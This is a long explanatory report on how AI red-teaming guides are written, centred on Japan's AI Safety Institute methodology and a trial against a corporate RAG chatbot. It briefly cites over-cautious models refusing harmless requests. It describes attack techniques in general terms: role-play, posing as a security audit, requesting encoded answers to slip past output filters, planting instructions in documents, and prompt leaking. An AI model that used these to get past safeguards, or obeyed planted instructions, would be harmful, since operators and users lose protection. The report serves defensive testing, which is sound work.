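# Red teaming methodology for AI: how guides to testing AI systems from an attacker's perspective are written and updated

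## What red teaming of AI is and what a guide to it must settle

Red teaming an AI system means attacking it, within limits agreed beforehand, to find out whether its protections work. Red teamers may be employees of the company that built the system, hired specialists or, occasionally, members of the public. They might try to make a chatbot reveal private data, or trick an automated assistant into doing something its owner forbade. Since 2024, governments, standards bodies, companies and volunteer groups have published methodology guides that explain how an organisation can plan, carry out, score and report such an attack.

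### From war games to chatbots

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of red teaming back hundreds of years, to warfare and religion. It traces the name to the US military of the 1960s, where a "red team" stood for the Soviet Union and a "blue team" for the United States.

Computer security then borrowed red teaming. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), written for the US standards agency NIST, describes what it calls covert testing. Senior management permits an attack on its own network without telling the technical staff who defend it. The testers try to learn how much damage an adversary could do, rather than list every weakness. They usually get in through one of the most basic weaknesses and stop at an agreed point, for instance when the next step would cause real damage.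 The guide also acknowledges a handicap that AI testers have inherited. Testers run out of time and avoid techniques that might crash the system, while criminals can take as long as they like and use whatever works.

Few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term "red teaming" when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). Nine months later it was in the news, when three organisations (AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence) invited the public to attack chatbots supplied by leading companies at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Mislove (2023) wrote for the White House science office, in *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, that the event had shown outside testers could find bias, discrimination and privacy problems as well as security holes. The organisers counted 2,244 participants,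 eight models and more than 17,000 conversations in their report, whose summary appears in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024).

The tricks that worked best in that report were asking for a story, asking the model to play a role, and speaking as an authority on the subject, all of which are hard to tell from ordinary use. People who mean no harm also talk to models in these ways, and they can accidentally steer a model towards the false answer they were hoping for.

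### The working vocabulary

Suppose a hotel chain puts an assistant on its website. The AI model is the large language model at the assistant's centre, a network trained on a great deal of text to produce more text. The chain probably rents it from another company. The AI system is the whole product: the model, the hidden instructions the chain has written for it (the system prompt), the filters, the documents it consults, the booking database and the chat window. This difference made some of the comparisons at DEF CON unreliable, because some companies had supplied research models with little safety training and others had supplied complete services with extra layers of protection. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) advises testers to attack the whole system, because a well-tested model from an outside supplier does not make the system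 around it secure.

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, what access and resources they have, and what they could damage. For the hotel, the attacker might be a guest with no technical skill and access only to the chat window, who wants a refund they are not owed. The hotel would need a different threat model for a thief who wants other guests' addresses.

Safeguards are the measures meant to stop harmful behaviour. The developer may have trained the model to refuse certain requests. The hotel may add an input filter, which blocks forbidden words before they reach the model, and an output filter, which checks the model's reply. The Japan AI Safety Institute notes that if the model can read pictures, a forbidden word inside a picture can get past a text filter.

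A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards should prevent. Michigan Public's *What happens when thousands of hackers try to break AI chatbots* (2023) gives an example from DEF CON, where a contestant got a chatbot to reveal a credit card number it was instructed to protect.

In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions that the model follows against its operator's wishes. In the direct form, the user types them. In the Japanese institute's example, a system prompt forbids phishing emails, and a user tells the model to disregard it and write one. In the indirect form, the instructions are in a document or web page that the model reads. For example, a guest asks a hotel's assistant to summarise reviews of a nearby restaurant, and one review contains a command to recommend a certain link, which makes the guest the victim. The term overlaps with jailbreaking,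 since the institute classes role-playing tricks, a common jailbreaking method, as direct prompt injection.

Indirect injection matters more as systems take in more text. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches documents and gives them to the model to answer from, as when the assistant looks up the cancellation policy before replying. The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a volunteer community that writes about software security, describes a second danger, which is that an attacker can ask a RAG system for data in plain language if a company has been careless about who may open which files. An agent also takes actions through tools over many steps. If the hotel's assistant can cancel the room and pay the refund itself, a successful injection costs money.

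Testers also differ in what they know. In black-box testing they have only the chat window, like any guest. In grey-box testing they know part of what lies behind it, perhaps the system prompt. White-box testers know the internals. (The word "covert" in the NIST guide concerns something else, namely whether the defenders know about the test.)

Finally, attack success rate can mean the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of attack goals that testers reached at least once. If they pursue ten goals, try each ten times and succeed once with each, the first figure is 10 per cent and the second is 100 per cent.

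### Benchmarks, penetration tests and audits

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that every model answers under the same conditions. This makes scores comparable, but it also means the questions aren't tailored to a specific system such as the hotel's assistant. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes red teaming as an effort to go beyond such tests of the model alone by imitating real attacks on complete systems.

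Red teaming is harder to distinguish from penetration testing. A penetration tester attacks a computer system to find its weaknesses. Feffer and colleagues, following older security literature, reserve "red teaming" for work that starts by modelling an adversary and surveys the weaknesses from that adversary's point of view. But AI red teams catalogue weaknesses on all the definitions compared below, which was not the purpose of the covert testers NIST describes. AI red teaming has kept the attacker's viewpoint from older red teaming and taken on much of the penetration tester's job. It also examines what the system writes, whereas the older kinds of testing mostly checked whether somebody could break in.

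An auditor checks a system against stated requirements. At the hotel, an auditor might compare the policy on guest data with the logs. Scarfone and colleagues call this kind of work examination, and they think it is more likely than testing to catch faults in policy and configuration. Feffer and colleagues cite a 2000 warning by Wood and Duggan that people who mistake a red team for auditors may share less about possible weaknesses.

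### Three definitions

The Japan AI Safety Institute, a government body, defines red teaming as a way to check whether an organisation's countermeasures and response arrangements work, given how attackers attack AI systems. Attackers are people who intend to abuse or destroy such systems. The definition therefore covers only problems caused by attackers, but these can be of many kinds, since the institute's idea of AI safety includes fairness, privacy and transparency as well as physical, psychological and economic harm.

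OWASP's broader definition of red teaming covers gaps in user safety, operator security, the trust of users and partners, and performance. OWASP says testers should take the view of an affected user as well as that of an adversary, and it counts the model and its output among the adversaries.

The third definition comes from *Executive Order 14110* (2023), President Biden's October order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. It defined red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", and gave harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen undesirable behaviour, and risks of misuse as examples. The order described adversarial methods as usual but did not require them, and so departed from the usual meaning of red teaming in security, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy observed in *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order*.

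One case shows how the three definitions differ. A guest with a nut allergy asks a hotel's assistant whether a dish is safe, and the assistant confidently gives the wrong answer, though nobody has attacked it. Under OWASP's definition this is a finding, since false statements and users' safety are both in scope, and under the order's definition it is a harmful output. Under the Japanese definition it falls outside red teaming unless somebody planted the error, for example by tampering with the menu file. The institute has a separate guide to evaluating AI safety in general, of which red teaming is one method, so the case can still be tested in another way, but an organisation that reads only the red teaming guide may never do so.

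The DEF CON finding about innocent users supports the wider view, because if ordinary conversation can produce the same failures as an attack, a test limited to attacks will misjudge how often the failures happen. But once "performance gaps" count, it is hard to distinguish red teaming from ordinary quality control. OWASP's guide is not quite consistent about how broad red teaming should be. Its quick-start pages describe red teaming as simulating adversarial behaviour and thinking like an attacker, so a manager who read only those pages would plan a narrower test than the later chapters call for. Indicator, a publication with a beginners' guide to red teaming consumer AI tools, avoids the problem by covering only safety. It leaves out security and privacy on the grounds that security testing takes different skills and tools.

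### The charge of security theatre

Feffer and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, studied what people were doing under the name "red teaming". They examined six exercises from public reports: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, Anthropic's on two versions of Claude, and the one at DEF CON. They also classified 104 research papers and read the comments that companies, campaign groups and individuals had sent to NIST after the executive order.

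The six exercises had little in common. Some teams ran a single round, and others used each round to choose what to probe next. One examined risks to national security, while most looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Crowdworkers and conference visitors had roughly 30 to 50 minutes for a task, while two other exercises ran for six or seven months before release. Testers short of time kept returning to whatever kind of harm was easiest to produce, so risks that take longer to reach may not have been tested at all.

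Reporting was just as uneven. Developers published examples of harmful output in three of the six cases, and in one of these they released a full set of 38,961 attacks. None gave the complete cost. Testers found problems in every exercise, but none of the exercises led to a decision to withhold the model. The researchers often could not tell whether anyone had dealt with the problems properly.

Of the papers, 20 relied on people to write and judge attacks by hand, 42 added AI models to that work, 14 used automated search, and 28 targeted a particular weakness in the model or its training. Feffer and colleagues also sorted the papers by harm. They found 69 that dealt only with harms whose definition is disputed, such as hate speech, and 19 on harms that nobody would accept, such as the leaking of private data. They concluded that the field spends too much effort on the disputed kind. This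 is their weakest argument. They concede in a footnote that researchers ask for bomb-making instructions because an answer proves that the safeguard is brittle, whether or not the answer itself worries them. Counting topics therefore reveals little about which risks researchers care about.

The comments to NIST are better evidence for the main complaint. Google wrote that the term "red teaming" is "often used as a catch-all". Companies with experienced red teams still asked for concrete guidance. Several commenters, including OpenAI and Mozilla, wanted model testing kept separate from system testing.

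Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red teaming as a solution to every risk verges on security theatre, meaning a display that reassures people without protecting them. They did not call the practice useless, and in all six exercises red teamers found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Their evidence was limited, because companies do more red teaming than they publish and six cases found through reports and news stories cannot represent an industry. But the published record supports their criticism, and regulators and customers have to judge from that same record.

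They proposed public guidelines and, as a start, offered a bank of questions for a team to answer before, during and after an exercise. The guides from the Japanese institute and OWASP are one answer to that proposal, supplying the common definitions, roles and order of work that the six exercises lacked. In July 2025, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* still found practice too narrowly concerned with technical flaws in models. Companies also don't have to show anyone the reports that a voluntary guide recommends unless a contract or a law requires it.

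### Six questions

The question bank contains dozens of questions, and six issues underlie most of them. If a guide doesn't settle one of these issues, the testers will settle it themselves, perhaps without noticing.

1. Who is the attacker? Some of the papers that Feffer and colleagues read assume a person who can only type prompts. Others assume someone who can tamper with the training data, or who can run a copy of the model without its safety training. A system that withstands the first may fall to the others in minutes. The guide must also decide whether the careless guest belongs on the list.

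2. What counts as harm? Somebody has to draw the line, and by somebody's values: one benchmark in the survey measures agreement with Chinese values, and other tests may reflect those of the English-speaking world. Too broad a line does damage too. Feffer and colleagues cite work in which models had become so cautious that they refused to help with buying a can of Coke.

3. What access do the testers get? Crowdworkers in the six exercises could only send prompts, while experts sometimes received versions with the safeguards removed. Inside knowledge can make up for some of the time that a real attacker has and a tester lacks, and OWASP thinks grey-box testing may yield more than black-box testing where a model is deeply woven into a business. A hotel that rents its model, however, cannot hand over internals it has never seen.

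4. What counts as success? On an ordinary network a stolen administrator's password settles the matter. With a language model, OWASP notes, a bad answer may come from the attack or may be one of the errors that a mostly accurate system makes anyway. So the guide has to say who or what acts as judge, and by which rule.

5. How many attempts do the testers make? The same input can produce different outputs, so an attack that fails in the test may work after launch. The Japan AI Safety Institute therefore wants the number of repetitions fixed together with the criterion for success. If an attack works one time in twenty, a tester who tries it five times will probably miss it. Even a test in which every attack fails, the institute warns, does not guarantee that real attackers will fail.

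6. Who sees the results? Google told NIST that many vulnerabilities need no publication unless users have to act, or unless someone has exploited the flaw and users have suffered. Several campaign groups wanted outsiders inside the testing from the start. Full publication gives attackers ideas, and silence leaves the hotel unable to find out whether anyone tested the model for the risks its guests run. Feffer and colleagues ask for at least one disclosure that gives away no attack: a list of the significant risks the team knowingly left untested.

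## Japan's guide: fifteen steps from plan to follow-up

The Japan AI Safety Institute published its *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* in September 2024 and released version 1.10 in March 2025, after trying the method on a system with document search. The guide is mainly for companies that build or supply products around a large language model, specifically the managers who run those products and the executives who decide what to spend on their safety. Only one of the fifteen steps is the attack itself. The rest are preparation, paperwork and repairs. Many of the gaps that Feffer and colleagues found in earlier exercises were in those areas, including uneven reports and repairs that nobody could trace.

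The institute's recurring example is a system that runs operating-system commands written by its language model. These commands tell the computer to do things such as delete a file or stop a program. The institute leaves the details open, but the system could be a maintenance assistant inside a company. An employee tells it that a server has run out of space, the model writes a command to delete old files, and another program runs the command. An attacker who can control what the model writes may gain control of the server.

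### Who does what

The project team builds and runs the product. Its key member is the system manager, whom the institute calls the "development and provision manager". This manager supplies the specifications and the test environment, keeps track of the release date, and later has the faults fixed.

The red team must include at least an attack planner, who also carries out the attacks, and experts on the AI system. The attack planner must know attack methods, real incidents and defences. The institute also requires the planner to be ethical, able to talk to everyone involved, and independent of the system manager. A company without such a person can hire one.

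The experts are data scientists and domain experts, who know the business the system serves. For a medical system, the institute suggests doctors, pharmacists, nurses and lawyers who know medical law. For the maintenance assistant, the domain experts would presumably be the administrators who know which servers the company cannot do without. The information systems, information security and risk management departments take part where they can contribute, and an executive has authority over the whole exercise.

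| Step | Work | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Propose the test and obtain management's approval | Project team |
| 2 | Find money, people and tools; hire outsiders if necessary | Project team |
| 3 | Study the system and write the plan | Red team |
| 4 | Prepare the test environment | Red team |
| 5 | Agree whom to call and when to stop | Red team |
| 6 | Write risk scenarios | Red team |
| 7 | Turn them into attack scenarios | Red team |
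| 8 | Carry out the attacks | Red team |
| 9 | Keep records | Red team |
| 10 | Announce the end and have the defences restored | Red team |
| 11 | Analyse the results | Red team |
| 12 | Write the results report and have others check its facts | Red team |
| 13 | Write the final report, with the effect on the business | Project team |
| 14 | Plan and make improvements | Project team |
| 15 | Check the improvements and test again if necessary | Project team |

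### Planning: steps 1 to 5

The proposal in step 1 sets out the threats, the purpose of the test, the target, the team, the schedule and the cost. In step 2 the system manager finds the resources. Outside testers will probably see confidential material, so the institute recommends a contract that covers secrecy and security measures, bans subcontracting, allows audits where necessary and settles who is liable if the test causes trouble.

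Most of the planning happens in step 3. The attack planner uses diagrams of the system and network to trace where the model's inputs come from and where its outputs go, and to find out whether somebody who controls the output could attack the rest of the system or network. The institute groups the possibilities into three usage patterns. The first concerns the model's output. A summary may be unfair or reveal personal information, a database query may change records, and a command may do almost anything the computer allows. The second concerns the sources the model consults, because an attacker can plant text in an internal database or on a web page. The third concerns the model itself, which an attacker can corrupt through its training data, especially if the system keeps learning from what users type. The maintenance assistant fits the first pattern, but the second also applies if it reads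 the company's manuals, and the third if it learns from its users.

The planner also lists the existing defences and any plug-ins, along with each plug-in's permissions. A plug-in with excessive permissions lets an attacker do far more damage.

The team then decides how much the testers will know about each component. If the company rents its model, testers can normally do only black-box testing. The provider may restrict the logs and the number of queries, and the testers can hardly check whether the model leaks personal data from its training, because they don't know what it was trained on. They can do white-box testing on the company's own code and any open-source parts. For example, a team might attack the maintenance assistant's rented model without seeing its internals, but read the source code of the program that runs the commands.

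The plan must also state how far the testers will go. They may show that an attack is possible, gather evidence that it would probably work, or confirm that it does work. When testing the maintenance assistant, they can stop once the model has written a destructive command, or they can let the command run. Stopping early leaves some doubt about whether a later check would have caught the command, and letting it run may wreck the machine.

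That makes the choice of environment important. A test on the live system is the most realistic, but it can slow the service for customers and set off alarms, and a system that learns from its users may also learn from the attacks. The team therefore has to ask beforehand how fully the company could restore the system. Testing is safer in a staging environment, a close copy of the live system, or in the development environment, where engineers build the product, but the results may differ. The team can choose separately for each attack. Letting the maintenance assistant run a destructive command seems sensible only on a disposable copy, though a tester could still try a harmless command on the live system.

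The institute also tells testers to avoid attacks that overload a rented model, because overloading it could harm the provider's other customers. It allows these attacks on components that only the company uses.

In step 4, the system manager hands over accounts, keys and logs, and the red team warns everyone whose systems the attacks might affect. Because the attacks can flood security staff with alerts, the red team may ask them to switch off some monitoring or ignore the alerts for a while. But the results report in step 12 is supposed to state whether the operators noticed the successful attacks, and operators who have switched off or ignored their alerts cannot show how they would respond to a real attack. Scarfone and colleagues, by contrast, describe covert tests that the defenders don't know about. The institute does not reconcile limiting alerts with testing detection. A company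 that wants to learn about detection would do well to leave the alerts on for at least some of the attacks.

In step 5, the red team confirms whom to call if something goes wrong with the system, normally by using the company's existing plan for security incidents. It also agrees with the others on the likely damage, the criteria for stopping or continuing, and how to repair whatever breaks. A real attack might also happen during the test, and staff who mistake it for the exercise will respond too late. If the testers find a critical and urgent vulnerability, they tell the people concerned at once instead of waiting for the report.

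The institute requires stop criteria but does not supply any. For the maintenance assistant, a team might decide to stop as soon as a command reaches a machine outside the test environment.

### Building a risk scenario: step 6

A risk scenario describes what could go wrong in a particular system, where it could happen and what the consequences would be. The attack planner builds it from the system's configuration, its usage patterns, the information that the company must protect, and a set of evaluation perspectives. These perspectives come from the institute's general guide to evaluating AI safety. The latest version, the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2026), describes the state that a system should reach under each of them. Red teamers must address seven:

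- **Control of toxic output:** the system holds back harmful material, such as information about terrorism or crime, and offensive language.
- **Prevention of misinformation, disinformation and manipulation:** the system has a way of checking facts before it answers, and it does not steer users' decisions.
- **Fairness and inclusion:** the output is free of bias and easy for people to understand.
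- **High-risk and unintended use:** nobody comes to harm because someone uses the system for an improper purpose.
- **Privacy protection:** the system protects personal data according to its importance.
- **Security:** nobody can leak secrets, or alter or stop the system, by manipulating it.
- **Robustness:** the output stays stable when the input is hostile, garbled or mistaken.

The institute leaves explainability, data quality and verifiability to other kinds of evaluation.

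The institute's definition of red teaming mentions only attackers, but under robustness the institute also tells teams to consider cases in which users come across harmful information by accident. A red team's risk scenarios could therefore include a hotel assistant's wrong answer about nuts.

Each company sets the standard its system must meet under each perspective. A system that handles no personal information, for example, does not need a high level of privacy protection. The scenarios must still cover all seven perspectives, and the team has to rework them if any perspective gets too little attention.

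The team develops the scenario in a brainstorming session. In the institute's example, the system runs its model's commands, and the attack planner begins by explaining that an attacker could use a malicious prompt to have any command run. Data scientists and security staff then judge how feasible this is, what the attacker would need and how far the damage would spread. They worry that an attacker could easily destroy or shut down the entire system. The system manager, the domain experts and the risk management department identify the business consequences: lost sales, missed opportunities, a damaged reputation, a falling share price and lawsuits from shareholders. An engineer working alone would probably not have considered these consequences, while a risk manager might not have known that a prompt could shut down the system.

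The institute also suggests inventing typical users, so that the team can picture what people would type and who would suffer from a bad answer.

A session like this usually produces more risks than the team has time to test. An annex to the Japan AI Safety Institute's guide offers a simple way to rank them. Feasibility scores 3 if an attacker needs no special knowledge and can use common tools, 2 if the attack takes basic technical knowledge and some changes to known techniques, and 1 if it takes advanced expertise or a new technique. Impact scores 3 for a complete shutdown or a direct leak of confidential information, 2 for the temporary loss of certain functions, and 1 for faults that staff can handle as part of their normal work. The team adds the two scores, and a total of 5 or 6 is a high risk that the company should deal with in the current system. If the total is 3 or 4, the company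 may wait until it next replaces the system. If the total is 2, it need not act.

If the team thinks an attacker could adapt a known trick to the maintenance assistant, it scores the risk 2 for feasibility and 3 for impact, which makes it a high risk.

Because the scores are added, an attack that would destroy the whole system but takes rare expertise scores 4, the same as an easy attack that causes a minor fault. A company with determined enemies should probably worry more about the destructive attack. The institute says its arithmetic is only an example and companies may use their own. In its version, the red team leader makes the final choice of what to test and writes down the reasons.

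### Turning it into an attack scenario: step 7

An attack scenario is a plan for bringing the risk about. It specifies the environment, the point of entry and the combination of techniques. One risk scenario can lead to several attack scenarios. The attacker might be a stranger on the internet, an employee, a contractor or an administrator inside the data centre. The point of entry might be the input box, the company's internal documents, an outside website or a connected database.

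The institute divides an attack on a language model system into three stages, in the order in which the attacker meets the defences. For the system that runs commands, they are as follows:

1. **Getting past the input checks.** The testers find out whether a prompt designed to produce a harmful command reaches the model. In other scenarios they may plant the instructions in a document that the model will read.
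2. **Obtaining the harmful output.** They find out whether the model then writes a command that its developers did not expect.
3. **Getting past the output checks.** They find out whether the system actually runs the command, and if so, what damage it does.

From these stages, the company can see which defences failed and which held. Suppose the maintenance assistant's filter lets the prompt through and the model writes the command, but a final check blocks it, so the server is unharmed. A tester who noted only the outcome would report a failed attack and miss that two of the three defences had failed, leaving the company relying entirely on the last.

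The stages fit some other risks less well. In another of the institute's examples, a system searches an internal database, and one member of the organisation might obtain confidential information about another member. The testers first check whether the database holds more of this information than it needs to. A tester posing as a member then asks for it, and the team sees whether the answer gets past the output checks. In an example about unfair answers, the testers begin by inspecting the training data for bias, which is not an attack and which a company that rents its model usually cannot do.

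The planner ranks the attack scenarios by the time and money available, and the team drops any that raise ethical, legal or social problems. In its report, the team must still describe the dropped scenarios that are high-risk. Feffer and colleagues proposed a similar disclosure of untested risks, but here only readers inside the company benefit, because the institute wants the report kept under strict security.

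### The three parts of the attack: step 8

Different attack scenarios often start with the same step. To get harmful advice or a destructive command from a model, the tester must first make it ignore its system prompt. Working through every scenario from the beginning would be inefficient, so the institute has testers look first for the tricks that several scenarios share.

The testers start by trying individual prompts on the model, without considering the system around it. They use many known attacks from research papers, blogs and databases. They may find that role-play works against the model but an instruction to begin its answer with a particular phrase does not. Nobody can try every possible prompt injection, so the testers either pick representative examples of each type or use a tool to run through a database. The tools report many false successes, so an expert has to check the promising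 ones by hand.

Next, they tailor the attacks to the system by working backwards. They start with the input that would make other parts of the system do harm. For the maintenance assistant, this is a damaging command in a form that the program behind the model will accept. Then they work out what the model would have to read to write that command, building on the tricks that have already worked. This takes knowledge of ordinary computer security as well as language models. They write down the attack as a procedure that somebody else could repeat. It may include more than typing prompts, such as planting false material in the company's internal documents.

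Finally, the testers attack the whole system. They enter the prepared prompts and check whether the harmful output does any harm, for example whether the maintenance assistant runs the command and what happens to the server. They change the prompts in response to what they see. The institute also recommends trying the same prompt several times.

A company that stopped after testing individual prompts could underestimate or overestimate the risk. A model that refuses every known attack might still write a harmful command if the request looked like routine maintenance. Another model might write anything, but the program that receives its output might run only a few safe commands.

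### Tools, experts and attacking agents

The institute wants testers to combine automated tools, human experts and AI agents, because each makes up for a weakness in the others.

Automated tools send stored attack prompts one after another. They cover known attacks quickly, and testers can repeat a run. The institute lists eight tools that support testing, including Microsoft's PyRIT and NVIDIA's Garak. But automated tools have difficulty going beyond their stored prompts or adapting to a particular system, and some cannot yet handle attacks that take several turns of conversation.

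An expert can read a reply and choose the next move, as a real attacker would. But the results depend on the expert, and two experts may find different things.

An attacking agent receives a goal and a strategy and writes its own prompts. It can save the experts time and sometimes finds a route they had not considered, but explaining the goal and strategy to it takes skill and some tuning. The institute wrote this in March 2025. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so a company starting now would probably give them more of the work.

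Under the institute's approach, tools do most of the testing with individual prompts, while experts and agents build and carry out the tailored attacks. The institute warns that attack tools alone measure only the risk from the prompts. A tool might report that the maintenance assistant's model wrote a forbidden command, but someone who knows the company has to determine what that command would have done to its servers.

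### Records and repairs: steps 9 to 15

The testers keep records throughout (step 9). They save all the logs their tools can produce. For attacks done by hand, the institute recommends a proxy, a program between the tester and the system that captures every attack. The testers also take screenshots of each successful attack and keep evidence of how far the damage went. The company will need these records to repeat the attacks and check whether its fixes work.

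When the attacks are over, the red team tells everybody and asks them to close the temporary accounts and restore any defences they had relaxed (step 10). If they forget, the test will leave the system weaker than before.

The attack planner then analyses the results with the system manager and the security staff, and writes the results report (steps 11 and 12). The report gives the date, conditions, routes of entry and scenarios. For each successful attack, it adds the aim, the actual prompts and replies, why the attack counted as a success, the risk to the system, and whether the operators noticed. It also includes suggested remedies, but does not cover the effect on the business. The system manager and others may correct factual errors.

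The system manager writes the final report with help from the domain experts and the risk management department (step 13). For the maintenance assistant, the results report would show that a certain prompt made the system run an unauthorised command, and the final report would include the estimated cost of a day without servers.

Keeping the two apart protects the evidence from arguments about money. But the system manager, who may have a release date to meet, makes the final decision on how serious the attack planner's findings are, even though the institute insists that the planner be independent of this manager. Management sees the final report "if necessary". Sending both reports to management is an easy way for a company to reduce the risk that the manager plays down the findings.

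In step 14 the manager draws up an improvement plan with the other departments, ordered by urgency and risk. The institute recommends working in stages. The company might that same day stop the maintenance assistant from running commands, then require a person to approve each command, and eventually rebuild the assistant so that it can run only a few safe ones. The plan should combine measures that prevent, detect and respond to attacks, and may include changes to how people work. The institute warns that no defence is certain to stop attacks on a model whose behaviour varies, so it advises using several at once and continuing to adjust them.

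Once management has approved the plan, the red team disbands. The project team then checks in step 15 whether the repairs have worked, by examining settings, reviewing documents or, if necessary, attacking again. By then the people who know the attacks best may have left, and whoever runs the new test will depend on the records from step 9. Repeating the recorded prompts shows only whether the repair stops those prompts. A company would learn more if it kept the attack planner on call to try variations.

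### Testing a system already in use

The first red teaming exercise should take place before release. The institute would like the red team to start thinking about risks while the company is still planning the product, because a late discovery can force engineers to redo their work. If someone had asked then whether the maintenance assistant needed to run arbitrary commands, the company might never have given it that ability. The team can test a large or complicated system part by part, as each part becomes ready.

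After release, the company should test again from time to time and whenever something important changes. The institute's examples include a new threat, a new or altered security measure, further training of the model, a revised system prompt, and changes in the world that make the model's training data out of date. A system that keeps learning from its users needs particular attention because it can change without anyone deciding to change it. A rented model is also difficult to track because the provider may change it without telling the company.

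These later tests can be narrower. The company may test each part of the system and then the whole, much as in a security audit, or focus on a single threat. For example, if the maintenance assistant gained control of the backups, a short test could check whether an attacker who deleted the files could now delete the backups too.

### What the institute leaves to the tester

The institute says exhaustive testing is impossible because people can phrase a request in so many ways, so testers have to concentrate on the largest risks. It warns that results vary between runs and that real attackers may succeed where every test attack has failed. It adds that red teaming is a poor way to discover tampering with training data unless the testers already have some idea of what to look for.

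The guide provides almost no numbers. Testers must decide what counts as a successful attack and how many attempts to make, but the institute recommends neither a criterion nor a number. It also doesn't specify what success rate a company may tolerate, how often to test, or what standard a system must meet to pass a retest.

This makes sense because the guide has to serve both a company with a recipe chatbot and one with a maintenance assistant, and any single threshold would be wrong for one of them. A company can probably tolerate a chatbot that swears in one attempt out of a thousand, but the same rate is alarming for an assistant that wipes a server.

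But without numbers, two companies can follow all fifteen steps and produce results that nobody can compare. A company that wants a reassuring result can make fewer attempts. The institute could have guarded against this without setting thresholds by requiring the results report to state how many times the testers tried each attack and how many times it worked. Its list of contents for the report includes neither figure.

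Companies also had trouble putting the advice into practice. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), they had to turn the institute's guides into specific test items and data before they could test anything. This work required expertise and trial and error, which was holding back the spread of safety evaluation. In September 2025 the institute released a free evaluation tool with test data, and companies can adapt the tool's code to their own systems.

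The list of seven perspectives in version 1.10 lacks two that the institute added to its general guide in July 2026. These are for AI agents and cover their autonomous behaviour and their interaction with the outside world. One of the general guide's new test items is whether a company can observe and control tasks that it has classed as high-risk, such as deleting files or gaining extra permissions. The maintenance assistant deletes files as part of its job. A team that used only the seven perspectives would probably treat this as a security matter and test whether an attacker could make the assistant delete the wrong files, but it might never test whether the assistant would delete them without an attacker.

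## How Japan's guide was revised after a trial

The Japan AI Safety Institute revised its guide six months after publishing it. Between the two versions, the institute used the guide to test an internal company chatbot. The revision kept the same fifteen steps, and most of the new material comes from that trial.

### The two versions compared

The Japan AI Safety Institute published version 1.00 of its guide on 25 September 2024 and version 1.10 on 31 March 2025. Both have the same eight chapters and almost the same headings.

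| Chapter | What changed in version 1.10 |
|---|---|
| 1. Introduction | New notes on the reasons for the revision and on the added documents; same definitions and intended readers |
| 2. About red teaming | New paragraph on weaknesses that do no direct harm; reworded advice on what to test and on results that vary |
| 3. Attack methods | New paragraph on attacks through images; new pointer to a separate catalogue of attacks |
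| 4. Roles | Same roles, but the introduction now recommends "experts from relevant domains" instead of "AI system experts" |
| 5. Timing | Same sections |
| 6 to 8. The fifteen steps | Same steps in the same order; new title for the first part of step 7 |

The institute also added flowcharts to help readers follow the process.

Two changes in chapter 2 affect what a company does. Version 1.00 called for tests based on the real system "when the risks are assumed to be high", so a company could skip them by assuming that its risks were low. In version 1.10, the Japan AI Safety Institute advises companies to work out the risks from the real system and deal with the highest first. The institute also added a paragraph calling it essential to fix weaknesses that do no damage themselves, such as one that only reveals how the system works inside, because they can still help an attacker prepare something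 worse.

Version 1.10 also adds that an attack may work one day and fail the next because the things around the model keep changing, as well as because of the model's randomness. For example, the documents a chatbot uses may have changed by the time a tester repeats an attack a month later.

### The chatbot and the attacks

The Japan AI Safety Institute published a sample final report from the trial, in Japanese. The target was a RAG system that searched the company's internal documents. Employees already used it for security work, and it had a basic filter for forbidden words. The company wanted to protect its know-how and personal information.

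The project team first decided how well the chatbot had to do under each evaluation perspective. It set a high standard for security, and also for misinformation, because a wrong answer about security could lead to an incident at a customer. The standard for toxic output was also high, but unusual in that the chatbot had to explain how hackers work, which security staff sometimes need to know, while refusing to help with topics such as chemical weapons. The team set a low standard for fairness and improper use because only employees used the chatbot and its answers did not go straight to customers.

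The report assigns roles to 17 people, five of them attackers, and the schedule covers four months. A small company would struggle to match that.

The team wrote seven risk scenarios:

- a malicious prompt makes the chatbot leak secrets or misbehave
- someone plants false data in the document store
- an attacker overloads the system
- a prompt produces harmful answers
- employees read documents they have no right to see, because the chatbot's permissions do not match those of the documents
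- an administrator uploads a restricted document by mistake
- garbled input makes the answers unstable

Each became three attack scenarios, one for each of the guide's three stages of an attack. That made 21, but the team dropped the three about mismatched permissions. The scenario table, reproduced in the Japan AI Safety Institute's detailed annex, shows that the team first rated such an attack fairly feasible, then lowered the rating because the environment did not manage access rights at all. If the company adds permissions, as the final report recommends, it will need to go back to this scenario.

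The testers ran about 10,000 stored prompts against the model alone, then attacked the whole system with 100 procedures. They had written 61 of these beforehand, altered or extended 12 as they went along, and invented 27 during the test. Seven succeeded or may have succeeded: four of the 61, one of the 12 and two of the 27.

Three of the seven got the chatbot to identify or describe confidential documents, for example by asking for files with secrecy labels. Two obtained harmful content, one by presenting the request as research and the other by posing as an official security audit and asking for an encoded answer, which might get past the output filter. A sixth made the chatbot ignore its required format and print a phrase the tester chose. The seventh may have revealed part of the system prompt, a weakness called prompt leaking. The report sorts all seven into three weaknesses: prompt injection,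 poor filtering of confidential documents, and possible prompt leaking.

The institute made some of these attacks easier by assuming beforehand that somebody had misfiled a confidential document and that an attacker had slipped a poisoned one into the store. It says it did this deliberately so that attacks would succeed. The trial therefore shows what the chatbot does with a misfiled document, but not how often people misfile them. The report lists no false answer caused by the poisoned document among the consequences. The chatbot may have resisted it, or the attacks may have been too weak.

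### Successful attacks, medium scores

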